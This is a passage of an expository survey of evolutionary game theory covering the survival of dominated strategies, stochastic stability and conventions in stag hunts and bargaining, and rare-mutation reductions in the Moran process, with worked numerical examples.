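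Cabrales and Sobel replied in the same year, in *On the Limit Points of Discrete Selection Dynamics*. In discrete time, the logarithm of a share changes by the logarithm of a payoff, and a logarithm bends downward as a square root does. To make the steps smaller, we can add a background number of offspring, *C*, that everyone has regardless of the game, so that growth depends on log(*C* + payoff). When *C* is large, this function is almost straight over the range of the game's payoffs, and the continuous-time argument works again. In Dekel and Scotchmer's game, *C* = 27 is enough, and no strategy's share can then grow by more than about 5% in a generation.

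In this result, how small the steps must be depends on the game. For any fixed *C*, the dominated strategy survives in some other game where the gap between it and the mixture is narrower. Viossat shows that dominated strategies are eliminated in every game if the steps keep shrinking, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Cabrales later described his finding with Sobel more generally, saying that if selection is slow enough, whatever the process approaches is a best response to the time average of past play. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so it cannot survive.

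### Rules that bring back unused strategies

Domination by another pure strategy looks like the safe case. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, showed that it is safe only for a narrow set of rules. They considered every dynamic that meets four conditions:

- It changes continuously with payoffs and shares.
- Growth and payoffs are positively correlated whenever the population is moving.
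- The population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- If an unused strategy is the best reply in a state that is not an equilibrium, some people start using it. This condition is called innovation.

For every such dynamic there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. One example is the Smith dynamic, in which people consider all strategies, including those nobody uses.

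The construction is easiest to follow for that dynamic. It starts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −2, so that play cycles forever. It then adds a strategy called Twin, which earns exactly what Scissors earns. People consider Scissors and Twin equally often, so the two gain members at the same rate, but the larger loses more, and their shares become equal. Lowering Twin's payoff by a small amount *d* in every state makes Scissors strictly dominate Twin but moves the cycle only slightly. Twin's share keeps returning to more than one sixth, and with a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors it can keep returning to any level below one half. Without the assumption that the rule treats strategies alike, the theorem guarantees only that the share stays above some positive number.

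These proofs work for small *d*, so Hofbauer and Sandholm simulated larger ones. Under the Smith dynamic, Twin's share of the population repeatedly reached at least 10% for *d* up to 0.31, and at least 1% for *d* up to 0.66. Under a rule in which people compare a strategy with the population average instead of with their own payoff, the limits were 0.14 and 0.22. Twin survives at larger *d* under the Smith dynamic because someone doing badly with rock or paper will switch to any strategy that does better.

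Innovation and continuity together allow the dominated strategy, Twin, to survive. When almost nobody uses a strategy but its current payoff is high, its proportional growth rate is huge, which can outweigh a small payoff disadvantage. Cycling is also essential, because if play settled down, it would settle at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy. Players who always switch to the exact best reply never choose Twin, but they have to detect arbitrarily small differences in payoffs.

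Pure imitation eliminates dominated strategies, but this result is fragile. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of Scissors to an exact Twin never changes, so even a tiny payoff disadvantage eventually drives Twin out. Any slight pull towards equal shares means the ratio no longer stays constant. In one of Hofbauer and Sandholm's examples, a dominated Twin survived under a rule that was nine tenths replicator and one tenth Smith. They agree that people will avoid a strategy they notice is dominated, but doubt that players in large, complicated games can always notice.

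### Copying that favours rare or common strategies

Dominated strategies can survive without any innovation. Standard models of imitation assume that a person meets one random member of the population, so the chance of considering a strategy equals its share of the population. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) changed only this step. In one of their rules, a person who meets someone with the same strategy tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Users of a common strategy often need these extra tries, which make them more likely to find an alternative, and this favours rare strategies.

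Suppose there are two strategies, one that always pays 1 and another that always pays *r*, which is less than 1. People make up to two tries, then adopt the strategy they find with a probability proportional to its payoff, without comparing it with their own. If *y* is the share using the worse strategy, the flow out of it is proportional to 1 + *y*, and the flow into it is proportional to *r*(2 − *y*). These are equal at

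*y* = (2*r* − 1)/(1 + *r*)

With up to two tries, a third of the population ends up using the worse strategy when its payoff is 80% of the better one's, and a fifth does when its payoff is two thirds of the better one's. It dies out only if its payoff is half the better one's or less. With up to *m* tries, it survives whenever *r*, the ratio of its payoff to the better one's, is greater than 1/*m*.

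This example makes the debatable assumption that people sometimes leave a better strategy for a worse one. If they switch only to strategies with higher payoffs, the worse strategy always disappears when there are only two. Mertikopoulos and Viossat proved that a worse strategy can still survive in games with four strategies in which play cycles, again by adding a slightly worse twin. If the rule favours rare strategies, the twin's share can stay above any chosen level below one half, from nearly all starting points. If the rule favours common strategies, for example because people meet several others and follow the majority, the twin's share can stay as close to 100% as desired, provided it starts out more common than the strategy that dominates it.

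The payoff gap in these theorems may have to be very small. The key assumption is that two strategies with equal payoffs grow at exactly equal rates, however common each is. Even a slight conformist or contrarian bias violates it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat point to earlier work in which a conformist bias lets cooperation, a strictly dominated strategy, survive in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Individuals who carry mixed strategies

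Dekel and Scotchmer also considered populations in which children inherit mixed strategies rather than pure ones. If every mixed strategy has some carriers at the start, dominated strategies vanish, even when time moves in whole generations. Some people now play the equal mix of A, B and C. They, and people whose mixes are close to it, out-reproduce D players in every generation, so the ratio argument applies directly. Once the dominated strategies have almost gone, the same reasoning removes those that become dominated in their absence. If the population starts instead with a large but finite random sample of mixed strategies, D's eventual share is very likely to be tiny.

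Ross Cressman used populations of this kind to define a demanding form of stability in *Strong Stability and Density-Dependent Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (1990). Each population has a finite set of types, each playing a pure or mixed strategy, and the types' shares follow the replicator dynamic. A strategy *p* is strongly stable if, for every set of types with some weighted average equal to *p*, the population's average strategy converges to *p* whenever it starts close enough.

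Strong stability is equivalent to evolutionary stability. The earlier proof for pure strategies, with types in their place, shows that an evolutionarily stable *p* is strongly stable. When *p* is a weighted average of the types, the product of the types' shares, each raised to the power of its weight, rises whenever the population's average strategy is near *p* but not equal to it. This drives the average to *p*. For the converse, if *p* is not evolutionarily stable, some mutant does at least as well as *p* when rare. In a population of these two types, the mutants do not die out, and the average never returns to *p*. The equal mix in Zeeman's game fails in this way when the types are the equal mix and always-A.

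Only the population's average behavior has to converge. In a hawk-dove population where some animals always play dove, some play hawk three quarters of the time and some play it half the time, the overall frequency of hawkish play goes to one half, but the mix of types can settle at many combinations that produce that frequency.

Checking a strategy against pure mutants, one at a time, is a much weaker test.

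| Payoff to the row | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose everyone plays A. A few B players earn 1 against A but 0 against each other, so they do worse than the A players, who always earn 1. The same is true of a few C players, so all-A resists each pure mutant. But mutants who each play B and C half the time earn 1 against A and 2.5 against each other, so they spread. A few pure B players and a few pure C players who arrive together also spread, since each earns 5 on meeting the other. All-A is therefore also unstable under the replicator dynamic. With only two pure strategies, checking against each pure mutant is enough, because any mixed mutant differs from the incumbents in the same direction as one of the pure mutants.

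## Theorems with vanishing noise: which convention lasts

In the stag hunt neither strategy dominates the other, so eliminating dominated strategies doesn't narrow the prediction. Under the replicator dynamic, the starting point decides whether a population ends up hunting stag or hare. In 1990 Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young added small, continual random shocks to the replicator dynamic and asked where a population would spend its time as the shocks shrank towards zero. In 1993 Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, replaced the shocks with occasional mistakes by the players.

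### Adding mistakes

Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model has one population of fixed size. In each period everyone plays everyone else and then adopts whichever strategy is doing better, except that each player errs with a small probability *ε*. In the original version, players compared the average earnings of the two strategies and ignored how their own switch would change the mix of strategies. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, follows Sandholm in calling this a form of imitation, and adds that a true best-response rule gives essentially the same results.

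Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, assumed even less knowledge. Different people play the game in each period. Each sees an incomplete sample of what others did, chooses the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. The incomplete samples help players coordinate. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two cafés but went to different ones last time. If each always goes where the other went last time, they can keep missing each other forever. If they instead reply to random samples from a longer record, they will eventually draw samples that lead them both to the same café.

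Without mistakes, either process ends in a convention in a game like the stag hunt, where everyone permanently plays the same strict equilibrium. Which equilibrium they play depends on history. With mistakes, the population can move from any state to any other. A standard result about random processes with finitely many states then guarantees a single invariant distribution, the same from every starting point. As *ε* goes to zero, this distribution approaches a limit, and the states with positive probability in that limit are called stochastically stable.

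### Counting errors

In a stag hunt with 100 players, each playing the other 99, a stag hunter earns 4(99 − *k*)/99 when *k* of the others hunt hare. This drops below 3, the payoff from hunting hare, when *k* reaches 25. Stag hunters then prefer hare, and the population can slide to all-hare with no further errors. Starting from all-hare, hunting stag is better only if at least 75 others do it, because 4 × 74/99 is just under 3. So 25 errors can end the stag convention, but ending the hare convention takes 75.

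The chance of 25 errors at once is of order *ε*²⁵, and the chance of 75 is of order *ε*⁷⁵. The population is therefore far more likely to leave all-stag than all-hare. The ratio of time spent at all-stag to time spent at all-hare is of order *ε*⁵⁰, which goes to zero with *ε*, so only the hare convention is stochastically stable.

With three or more conventions, a population can also move from one to another through a third. Suppose the moves require the following numbers of errors.

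| Errors needed | To reach A | To reach B | To reach C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | – | 20 | 60 |
| Starting from B | 60 | – | 30 |
| Starting from C | 70 | 45 | – |

The method for such cases comes from the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell. It uses trees, each with one convention as its root and one arrow out of every other convention, drawn so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The stochastically stable conventions are the roots of the trees with the fewest total errors along their arrows. For C, the tree with the fewest errors goes from A to B and from B to C, with a total of 50. The minimum is 65 for B and 100 for A, so C is stochastically stable.

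The method works because a state's weight in the invariant distribution is exactly proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it, where each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. Each probability is roughly a constant times *ε* raised to the number of errors, so each product is roughly a constant times *ε* raised to the total number of errors in the tree. When *ε* is tiny, the trees with the fewest errors outweigh all the others together. If play without errors ends in a cycle instead of a convention, the whole cycle counts as one item in the tree.

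With ten conventions there are a hundred million trees for each root. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* (Ellison, 2000) gives a shortcut that also bounds the waiting time. A convention's radius is the smallest number of errors that takes the population out of its basin of attraction. Its coradius is the smallest number that brings the population into the basin from the starting point that requires the most errors. If the radius exceeds the coradius, the convention is the only stochastically stable one, and as *ε* shrinks the expected wait to reach it grows no faster than 1/*ε* raised to the coradius.

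In the example, C has a radius of 45, but reaching it from A takes 50 errors, by way of B, so the original test fails. Those 50 errors need not happen all at once, because the population can stay at B between the two steps. Ellison's modified coradius accounts for this by subtracting the radius of each intermediate stop. Subtracting B's radius of 30 leaves 20 for the journey from A, while the journey from B still takes 30. The modified coradius is therefore 30, the test succeeds, and the wait is of order 1/*ε*³⁰ instead of 1/*ε*⁵⁰. Even the modified test does not settle every game, and *A ‘Dual’-Improved Shortcut to the Long Run* gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

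### Risk dominance, and a dominated action that overturns it

The stag hunt result holds for every symmetric two-by-two coordination game. The risk-dominant action is the best reply to an even split, so upsetting its convention takes errors by more than half the population, while upsetting the other takes errors by fewer than half. In a population large enough for rounding not to matter, the risk-dominant convention is therefore the stochastically stable one, no matter how much higher the other's payoff is. Weidenholzer gives a version for games with more strategies, in which a strategy's convention is selected if that strategy is the only best reply whenever at least half the population uses it, but many games have no such strategy.

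Adding an action that no sensible player would choose can reverse the prediction. Weidenholzer attributes this objection to Kim and Wong, and adding sabotage to the stag hunt shows how it works. A saboteur always earns −1. A hare hunter who meets a saboteur earns −27, and a stag hunter who meets one earns 0, the same as against a hare hunter. Stag earns more than sabotage against every opponent, so sabotage is strictly dominated. But suppose ten hare hunters sabotage by mistake. Each remaining hare hunter now faces 89 hare hunters and 10 saboteurs and earns (3 × 89 − 27 × 10)/99, slightly less than zero, while stag would earn exactly zero. So ten errors are enough to lead from all-hare to all-stag. Returning to all-hare still takes 25 errors, so the stag convention is now the stable one. This can happen because errors are uniform, which makes players as likely to choose a disastrous action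 by mistake as a harmless one.

### How long the wait is

Suppose each of the 100 players errs 10% of the time, a high rate, and everyone revises in every period. The chance of at least 25 errors in one period, enough to end an established stag convention, is about 1 in 76,500, so the convention lasts about 76,500 periods on average. With 200 players, it lasts about 1.1 billion periods. With 100 players and a 5% error rate, it lasts about 55 billion. An established hare convention among 100 players who err 10% of the time lasts more than 10⁵² periods.

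Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, saw such waits as a weakness of models in which everyone meets everyone, and shortened them by changing who meets whom. Suppose the 100 hunters stand on a circle and each plays only with the two people next to them. A hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour would earn only 2 on average from stag, so hare is the better choice. If two adjacent players switch to hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to keep hunting it. Their outer neighbours then join them, and the cluster grows by two players per period until everyone hunts hare after 49 periods. Moving everyone back to stag would take at least 50 errors, because the errors would have to break up every adjacent pair of hare hunters. Two errors are enough to start the spread of hare on a circle of any size, so the wait for it to begin does not grow with the population.

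Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, found that when interaction is local, hare hunting can take over even if no player makes errors, as long as players update in a random order. Some players must hunt hare at the start, because an all-stag population would not change without errors.

According to Weidenholzer, local interaction also answers other objections. He cites an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that contagion makes the prediction independent of how errors arise if the population is large enough, and his own result that adding dominated strategies no longer changes the prediction. He also warns against using the local model to defend the global one, because the two can select different conventions in three-strategy games where no strategy is a best reply whenever at least half of a player's opponents use it.

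Players who can choose their neighbours may escape the risk-dominant convention. In several models that Weidenholzer surveys, players can move between locations as well as change strategy. A stag hunter with hare-hunting neighbours then leaves instead of switching to hare, the hare locations empty, and players settle on the efficient convention. If some players cannot move, both conventions can persist.

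### Errors that depend on the situation

The results on error counting so far assume the same *ε* in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, found this hard to reconcile with the usual reading of errors as experiments, because people who earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to try something else. Suppose the error rate in the stag hunt is *ε* in the basin of all-hare but *εᵃ* in the basin of all-stag, with *a* greater than one. The chance of ending the stag convention is of order *ε*²⁵ᵃ, compared with *ε*⁷⁵ for the hare convention. If *a* is more than 3, the stag convention keeps all the weight. In Bergin and Lipman's example, upsetting the better convention takes errors by two fifths of the population and upsetting the other takes three fifths, so in a large population the prediction changes at *a* = 3/2.

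Their theorem covers any finite process. For any long-run division of time that is possible without errors, such as all of it at one strict equilibrium, or 30% at one and 70% at another, there are error rates, all going to zero, that produce that division in the limit. With two conventions, we can fix the sum of the two error rates at some tiny number and shift it gradually from one convention to the other. If errors never happen at all-stag, the population eventually gets there and never leaves, and the same holds for all-hare. The division of time changes continuously as the errors shift, so it takes every value in between.

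This works only if the error rates shrink at different speeds. If stag hunters err half as often as hare hunters, the chance of 25 errors falls by a factor of about 34 million. But that factor stays the same as *ε* shrinks, while *ε*⁵⁰ goes to zero, so the hare convention is still the one that lasts.

Van Damme and Weibull (2000) replied in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*. In their model players can reduce their chance of a mistake, but each further reduction takes more effort, and eliminating mistakes altogether would take infinite effort. Players therefore take more care when they would lose more from a mistake. In the stag hunt a player who makes a mistake loses 1 at all-stag and 3 at all-hare. With one of their effort functions, the mistake probability is roughly proportional to *δ* divided by the loss, where *δ* is the weight that players put on effort.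 Mistakes at all-hare are then about a third as common as at all-stag. As *δ* goes to zero, both probabilities vanish at the same rate, so counting errors still gives the right answer.

In a symmetric two-by-two coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a player who errs alone loses more. Van Damme and Weibull conclude that its basin is deeper as well as larger. For games with more players and strategies, they need a regularity condition on the cost of effort. In an example that violates it, the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected but may not be the only stable one.

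Ivar Kolstad argues that their result depends on players considering payoff losses when they decide how careful to be, not on the cost of control. I think this isolates the disagreement, which is about what makes players careful. If they experiment less when they earn a lot, the stag convention is protected, because it pays 4 and the hare convention pays 3. If they err less when they would lose more by deviating, the hare convention is protected, because deviating loses 3 there and only 1 at all-stag. Theory cannot decide between these assumptions, but some of the laboratory experiments covered later measure how people's errors vary.

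### Uniform errors and logit errors

The logit rule is another common way to make mistakes rarer when they lose more payoff. A player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/*η*), where *η* is the level of noise, so a mistake that loses *d* has a chance of roughly e^(−*d*/*η*). As *η* goes to zero, mistakes with larger losses become rarer than those with smaller losses without limit, so we have to add up losses instead of counting errors. Suppose that the 100 hunters revise one at a time. When they leave all-stag, the first deviator loses 1 and the 25th loses almost nothing, for a total of about 12.5. When they leave all-hare, the losses start at 3 and total about 112.5. Measured by the exponent in the probability of leaving, the hare convention is three times as hard to leave as the stag convention under uniform errors and nine times as hard under logit errors.

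Both rules therefore select hare. Norman's *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (2003) reports Blume's result that the standard predictions survive under a large class of error rules that satisfy a symmetry condition. Norman also adapts Ellison's test to errors that vary with the state, replacing error counts with the probability of the most likely path. A standard shortest-route algorithm can find this path if the length of each step is minus the logarithm of its probability. Norman shows that the most likely path still stops at every convention that is a genuine intermediate step.

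Logit errors can also greatly shorten the wait if the noise is small but does not vanish. Gabriel Kreindler and Young studied this case in models where everyone meets everyone. In the stag hunt, suppose *η* is such that a player in an all-stag population errs 3% of the time. As a few people switch to hare, hunting stag becomes less attractive and errors become more frequent. By the time 7.5% hunt hare, a revising player picks hare about 8% of the time, so the share of hare hunters keeps growing. In large populations, it passes one half after about 15 revisions per player, regardless of population size. If the error rate at all-stag is below about 2.7%, the drift stops while most people still hunt stag, and the wait again grows exponentially with the population.

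Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, put the noise in the learning. Their players compare their latest average payoff, plus a random shock, with a fixed aspiration. Players who fall short abandon their strategy and copy a randomly chosen person. A single mutation is enough to start a move away from a convention, since noisy learning can complete it, and the wait for such a move can be much shorter than with best responses and rare errors. The selected convention can change too. Suppose the aspiration in the stag hunt is 3 and the shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Hare hunters then fall short half the time, while stag hunters in a mostly-stag population almost never do. Sandholm finds the long-run winner in such processes by summing the logarithm of the ratio between the two switching rates over all population states, and in this example the sum favours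 stag.

### Bargaining

In a second 1993 paper, Young used the same method to study how customary divisions arise, for instance between landlords and tenants who share a harvest of 100 units. A landlord and a tenant each demand a whole number of units. If the demands total at most 100, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Any split that gives each side something and uses up the harvest is a strict equilibrium, so equilibrium alone rules out very little. Each side replies to a sample of the other side's past demands and occasionally errs.

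Suppose that custom gives landlords 30 and tenants 70, and that some landlords mistakenly demand 31. A tenant can keep asking for 70 and sometimes get nothing, or ask for 69 and always get it. Asking for 69 is better once more than 1 in 70 of the landlords in the tenant's sample have demanded 31. A landlord concedes a unit only if more than 1 in 30 of the tenants in the landlord's sample have demanded 71. The side with the larger share concedes more easily, so the custom drifts towards an even split, where the threshold is 1 in 50 for both sides.

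This assumes that both sides value every unit equally. If tenants are risk-averse and value an amount by its square root, about half the share of errors in their sample is enough to make them concede, 1 in 140 when they have 70. The custom then settles at about 67 for landlords and 33 for tenants. In general, it settles close to the split that maximises the product of the two sides' utilities. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which Nash had derived from abstract conditions on a reasonable agreement. If both sides value every unit equally but landlords look at twice as many past cases as tenants do, it takes twice as many errors to make up a given share of the landlords' sample, and landlords get two thirds of the harvest.

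The result depends on the form of the game and of the errors. If the two sides must name exactly the same split or get nothing, and errors are uniform, the most disruptive mistake is now a very generous offer. Landlords who get 30 will switch if about 23% of tenants offer them nearly everything, because 0.23 × 100 is about equal to 0.77 × 30. Tenants who get 70 will switch only if about 41% of landlords do the same for them. The most durable custom gives each side the same fraction of the best payoff it could get, known as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. With the risk-averse tenants, it gives landlords about 62 units instead of 67.

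It is odd, though, to assume that tenants err by giving the harvest away. If people deviate only to ask for more for themselves, and are equally likely to do so however much payoff they lose, the most durable custom is again the Nash bargaining solution. If they deviate only to ask for more but follow the logit rule, they are less likely to deviate when they would lose more. To shift the custom by one unit, about half of one side must insist on the new split, and each of them loses their whole current payoff while holding out. The side that earns less has less to lose, so the custom moves in its favour until the two sides' payoffs are equal. Unlike the Nash solution, this prediction requires payoffs on a common scale.

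## Theorems with rare mutations: when one-strategy populations are enough

Error counting works because a few deviants always return to the convention, so a convention ends only when many people err at about the same time. This can fail if people sometimes copy someone who is doing worse, because a single mutant's strategy can then spread by luck until everyone uses it. When mutations are rare enough, the long-run outcome depends only on how often a single mutant's strategy takes over a population in which everyone else uses the same strategy.

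### The Moran process

Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, studied this case with the Moran process, a model of births and deaths from population genetics. A population has *N* members, each with a pure strategy, and every step runs as follows:

1. Each member earns its average payoff against all the others.
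2. One member has an offspring. The chance of being the parent is proportional to payoff, so payoffs must be positive.
3. The offspring takes its parent's strategy or, with a small probability, mutates to another.
4. The offspring replaces a member picked at random.

The same equations describe imitation if, in each step, one person reconsiders and adopts each strategy with a probability equal to its users' share of the population's total payoff. People are therefore more likely to copy a strategy when its users earn more or when it has more users, but they sometimes switch to the worst strategy in use.

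Suppose *k* members use A and the rest use B, and let *r*ₖ be the payoff of a B user divided by that of an A user. Without mutation, each fall in the number of A users is *r*ₖ times as likely as a rise. A standard calculation for random walks then gives the fixation probability of a single A user among B users:

*ρ* = 1 / (1 + *r*₁ + *r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₁*r*₂*r*₃ + …)

The last term of the sum is the product of all *N* − 1 ratios. If the two strategies always have equal payoffs, every ratio is one and the fixation probability is 1/*N*.

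### Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem

With more than two strategies, no comparably simple formula gives the invariant distribution of the whole process. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, showed how to do without one. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Without mutation, a strategy that nobody uses stays unused, and every mixed population eventually reaches a one-strategy state.
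- Single mutants enter a one-strategy state at a rate proportional to a small number *ε*, and the chance that two enter at once shrinks faster than *ε*.
- Single mutants link the one-strategy states well enough to produce a unique long-run distribution. It is sufficient that any mutant can arise anywhere and has some chance of taking over.

As *ε* goes to zero, the invariant distribution then puts all its weight on the one-strategy states. These weights are the invariant distribution of a small Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on the present one) with one state per strategy. The chance of moving from all-*i* to all-*j* is the rate of mutation from *i* to *j* times the fixation probability of a single *j* among *i* users.

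The proof uses only the moments when everyone in the population has the same strategy. Between two such moments, almost always either nothing changes or one mutant appears and its strategy then takes over or dies out. The share of time with two strategies present is of order *ε*, and the share with three or more is smaller still. How strategies perform when three are present together therefore doesn't affect the result.

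The saving is large. A hundred players with ten strategies have more than four trillion possible population states, while the small chain has ten.

The theorem covers many kinds of noisy imitation. *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) lists the Moran process, several rules for comparing payoffs with another person, and Binmore and Samuelson's model of dissatisfied players. The theorem does not cover best response, because best response can bring back a strategy that nobody uses. It also does not cover learning from one's own payoffs. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) reports that the Moran process and imitation need mutation to have a well-defined long-run distribution, while two rules under which players judge only their own payoffs have one even without mutation.

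### Three strategies, worked through

Fudenberg and Imhof illustrated the theorem with this game under the Moran process.

| Payoff to the row | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

Each strategy is the only best reply to itself, so all three one-strategy states are strict equilibria. With ten players, the formula above gives these fixation probabilities.

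| One mutant among ten players | Mutant plays 1 | Mutant plays 2 | Mutant plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others play 1 | – | 0.0044 | 0.0052 |
| Others play 2 | 0.0168 | – | 0.0463 |
| Others play 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0033 | – |

All are well below the 0.1 of a mutant that makes no difference to payoffs, because every mutant starts at a disadvantage.

If all mutations are equally likely, the long-run weights follow from the tree formula used for error counting, with these probabilities on the arrows. Three trees lead to strategy 1:

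- 2 → 1 and 3 → 1 contribute 0.0168 × 0.0263, about 0.00044.
- 3 → 2 → 1 contributes 0.0033 × 0.0168, about 0.00006.
- 2 → 3 → 1 contributes 0.0463 × 0.0263, about 0.00122.

They add up to 0.00172 for strategy 1, and the totals for strategies 2 and 3 are 0.00015 and 0.00053. Dividing each total by the sum of all three gives long-run weights of 0.716, 0.061 and 0.223.

With fifty players the weights are 0.082, 0.000 and 0.918, so strategy 3 replaces strategy 1 as the usual state. A lone user of 3 among users of 1 earns 0.1 while the others earn about 1, which makes strategy 3 hard to establish in a population of any size. But once about 31% of players use it, it does better than strategy 1. As the population grows, takeovers become rarer in both directions, roughly like e^(−0.20*N*) from 1 to 3 and e^(−0.30*N*) from 3 to 1, so the weight on strategy 3 increases.

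Fudenberg and Imhof then changed only the mutation rates. Supposing that users of strategy 2 make fewer mistakes than the others, they cut the rates out of strategy 2 from 0.1 to 0.001. With ten players, the weights become 0.101, 0.867 and 0.032. Every tree that leads to 1 or 3 contains an arrow out of 2, so each of those totals falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, while the total for 2 stays the same. A fixed ratio between error rates makes no difference in the limit under error counting, but it matters here because one mutation is enough to end any convention. With fifty players, strategy 2 gets a weight of only 0.004 even after the change, because differences in fixation probability grow exponentially with the population and outweigh any fixed ratio of mutation rates.

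### Which equilibrium wins in large populations

In a two-strategy game with two strict equilibria, all the weight goes to one of them as the population grows, except in exact ties. An example from Fudenberg and colleagues shows that this equilibrium need not be risk-dominant.

| Payoff to the row | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 24 |

All-A wins even though B earns more against an even split (12.5 versus 12) and everyone is better off at all-B than at all-A. The ratio of the two fixation probabilities is a product of payoff ratios, one for each possible number of A users, so the comparison depends on each strategy's average log payoff across all possible mixes. That average is about 2.47 for A and 2.32 for B. B's payoff ranges from 1 to 24, and such wide variation lowers the average logarithm, as it did in the discrete-time models in which dominated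 strategies survived.

With more strategies, Fudenberg and Imhof's 2008 paper uses the trees again. An arrow's weight is now the exponential rate at which the fixation probability falls as the population grows, and the tree with the lowest total weight usually identifies the winner. The winner can differ from the equilibrium with the largest basin under the replicator dynamic. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of three languages, where the payoff measures how well two speakers communicate.

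| Payoff to the row | Other speaks 1 | Other speaks 2 | Other speaks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Language 2 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Language 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Speakers of languages 2 and 3 understand each other well. Under the replicator dynamic, language 1 has the smallest basin, attracting 31% of starting points, compared with 35% for language 2 and 34% for language 3. But language 1 wins in the Moran process with rare mutation and a large population, because challengers arrive one language at a time and speakers of languages 2 and 3 never support each other against it.

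Frequent mutation reverses this. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives tests for large populations in which payoffs only slightly affect reproduction. When mutation is rare, the test compares strategies in pairs, and language 1 beats both rivals. When mutation is so common that all strategies stay about equally frequent, a strategy gains if it does better than average against an equal mix of all strategies. Language 1 earns 4 against that mix, and the other two earn about 5.7 each.

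In repeated games, the result also depends on whether the number of rounds is finite or infinite. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) compared four strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma: always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) and win-stay, lose-shift (cooperate first, then keep an action that paid well and change one that did not). For any finite number of rounds, the long-run distribution concentrates on always defecting as the population grows. With infinitely many rounds, tit-for-tat gets two thirds of the weight and win-stay, lose-shift one third if the latter is a strict equilibrium against defectors, and otherwise tit-for-tat gets all of it. Tit-for-tat beats defection only after reaching some share of the population. More rounds lower that share, but in a larger population the same share is more people. Fudenberg and Imhof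 proved that medium-sized populations playing many rounds behave like the case with infinitely many rounds.

### One population for each role

*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the reduction to games with roles, such as owners and intruders, where each role has its own population. While a mutant spreads among owners, all intruders use the same strategy, so the mutant's advantage over other owners stays constant. This makes all the ratios in the fixation formula equal, so its sum has a simple closed form.

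In hawk-dove, after adding 2 to every payoff to make them positive, a hawk owner facing dove intruders earns 4 and a dove owner earns 3. A hawk mutant among dove owners therefore takes over with probability about 1/4. If both populations are all hawks, a dove mutant earns twice as much as a hawk and takes over its population about half the time. Once one population is all hawks and the other all doves, mutants rarely take over. With fifty players in each population, even the mutant most likely to succeed does so only about once in five million tries. The process therefore spends nearly all its time at these two strict equilibria, half at each. They are also the attractors of the two-population replicator dynamic, so the reduction and the continuous theory agree in this game.

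### How rare the mutations must be

They disagree when hawks and doves belong to a single population, where a mixture can last so long that the next mutation arrives before it ends. *How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) works out when the one-strategy reduction is accurate. In its model, a randomly picked player compares payoffs with another and copies the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*β*·gap)), where the gap is how much more the other earns and *β* is the intensity of selection. The error is the difference between the true invariant distribution and the one that the reduction gives.

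For two-strategy games without a stable mixture, considering only one-strategy populations is enough if the mutation rate is well below 1/(*N* ln *N*), because a mutant takes over or vanishes within about *N* ln *N* steps. For games like hawk-dove, it is enough only if the rate is below about *N*^(−1/2) e^(−*N*). With *N* = 50 players, the two bounds are 0.005 and 2.7 × 10⁻²³.

The second number shows how the bound scales but not its exact size, since the exponent depends on the payoffs and on *β*. With the hawk-dove payoffs used earlier and *β* = 1, it is about *N*/4 instead of *N*. For that case the formulas of Wu and colleagues give these figures:

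| Players | Average length of mixed play after one mutation |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 2,800 steps |
| 50 | about 7 million steps |
| 100 | about 2.6 trillion steps |

Each step gives one player a chance to revise, so in a population of fifty, seven million steps give each player about 140,000 chances. Such a population spends half its time with both hawks and doves present even when only one revision in seven million is a mutation. The reduction to one-strategy populations puts 88% of the weight on all-hawk and 12% on all-dove whatever the population size, and none on the half-and-half mixture.

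The bounds are proved only for two strategies. Wu and colleagues speculate that the milder bound also holds for games with more strategies if no subset of them can coexist stably. If selection is so weak that *Nβ* stays around one, the milder bound applies even to hawk-dove. Applied work often uses the reduction less cautiously. For example, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) uses it on the ground that it remains valid well beyond the limit of vanishing mutation. This reasoning is sound for pure coordination, but not where strategies can coexist.

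### Taking the population limit first

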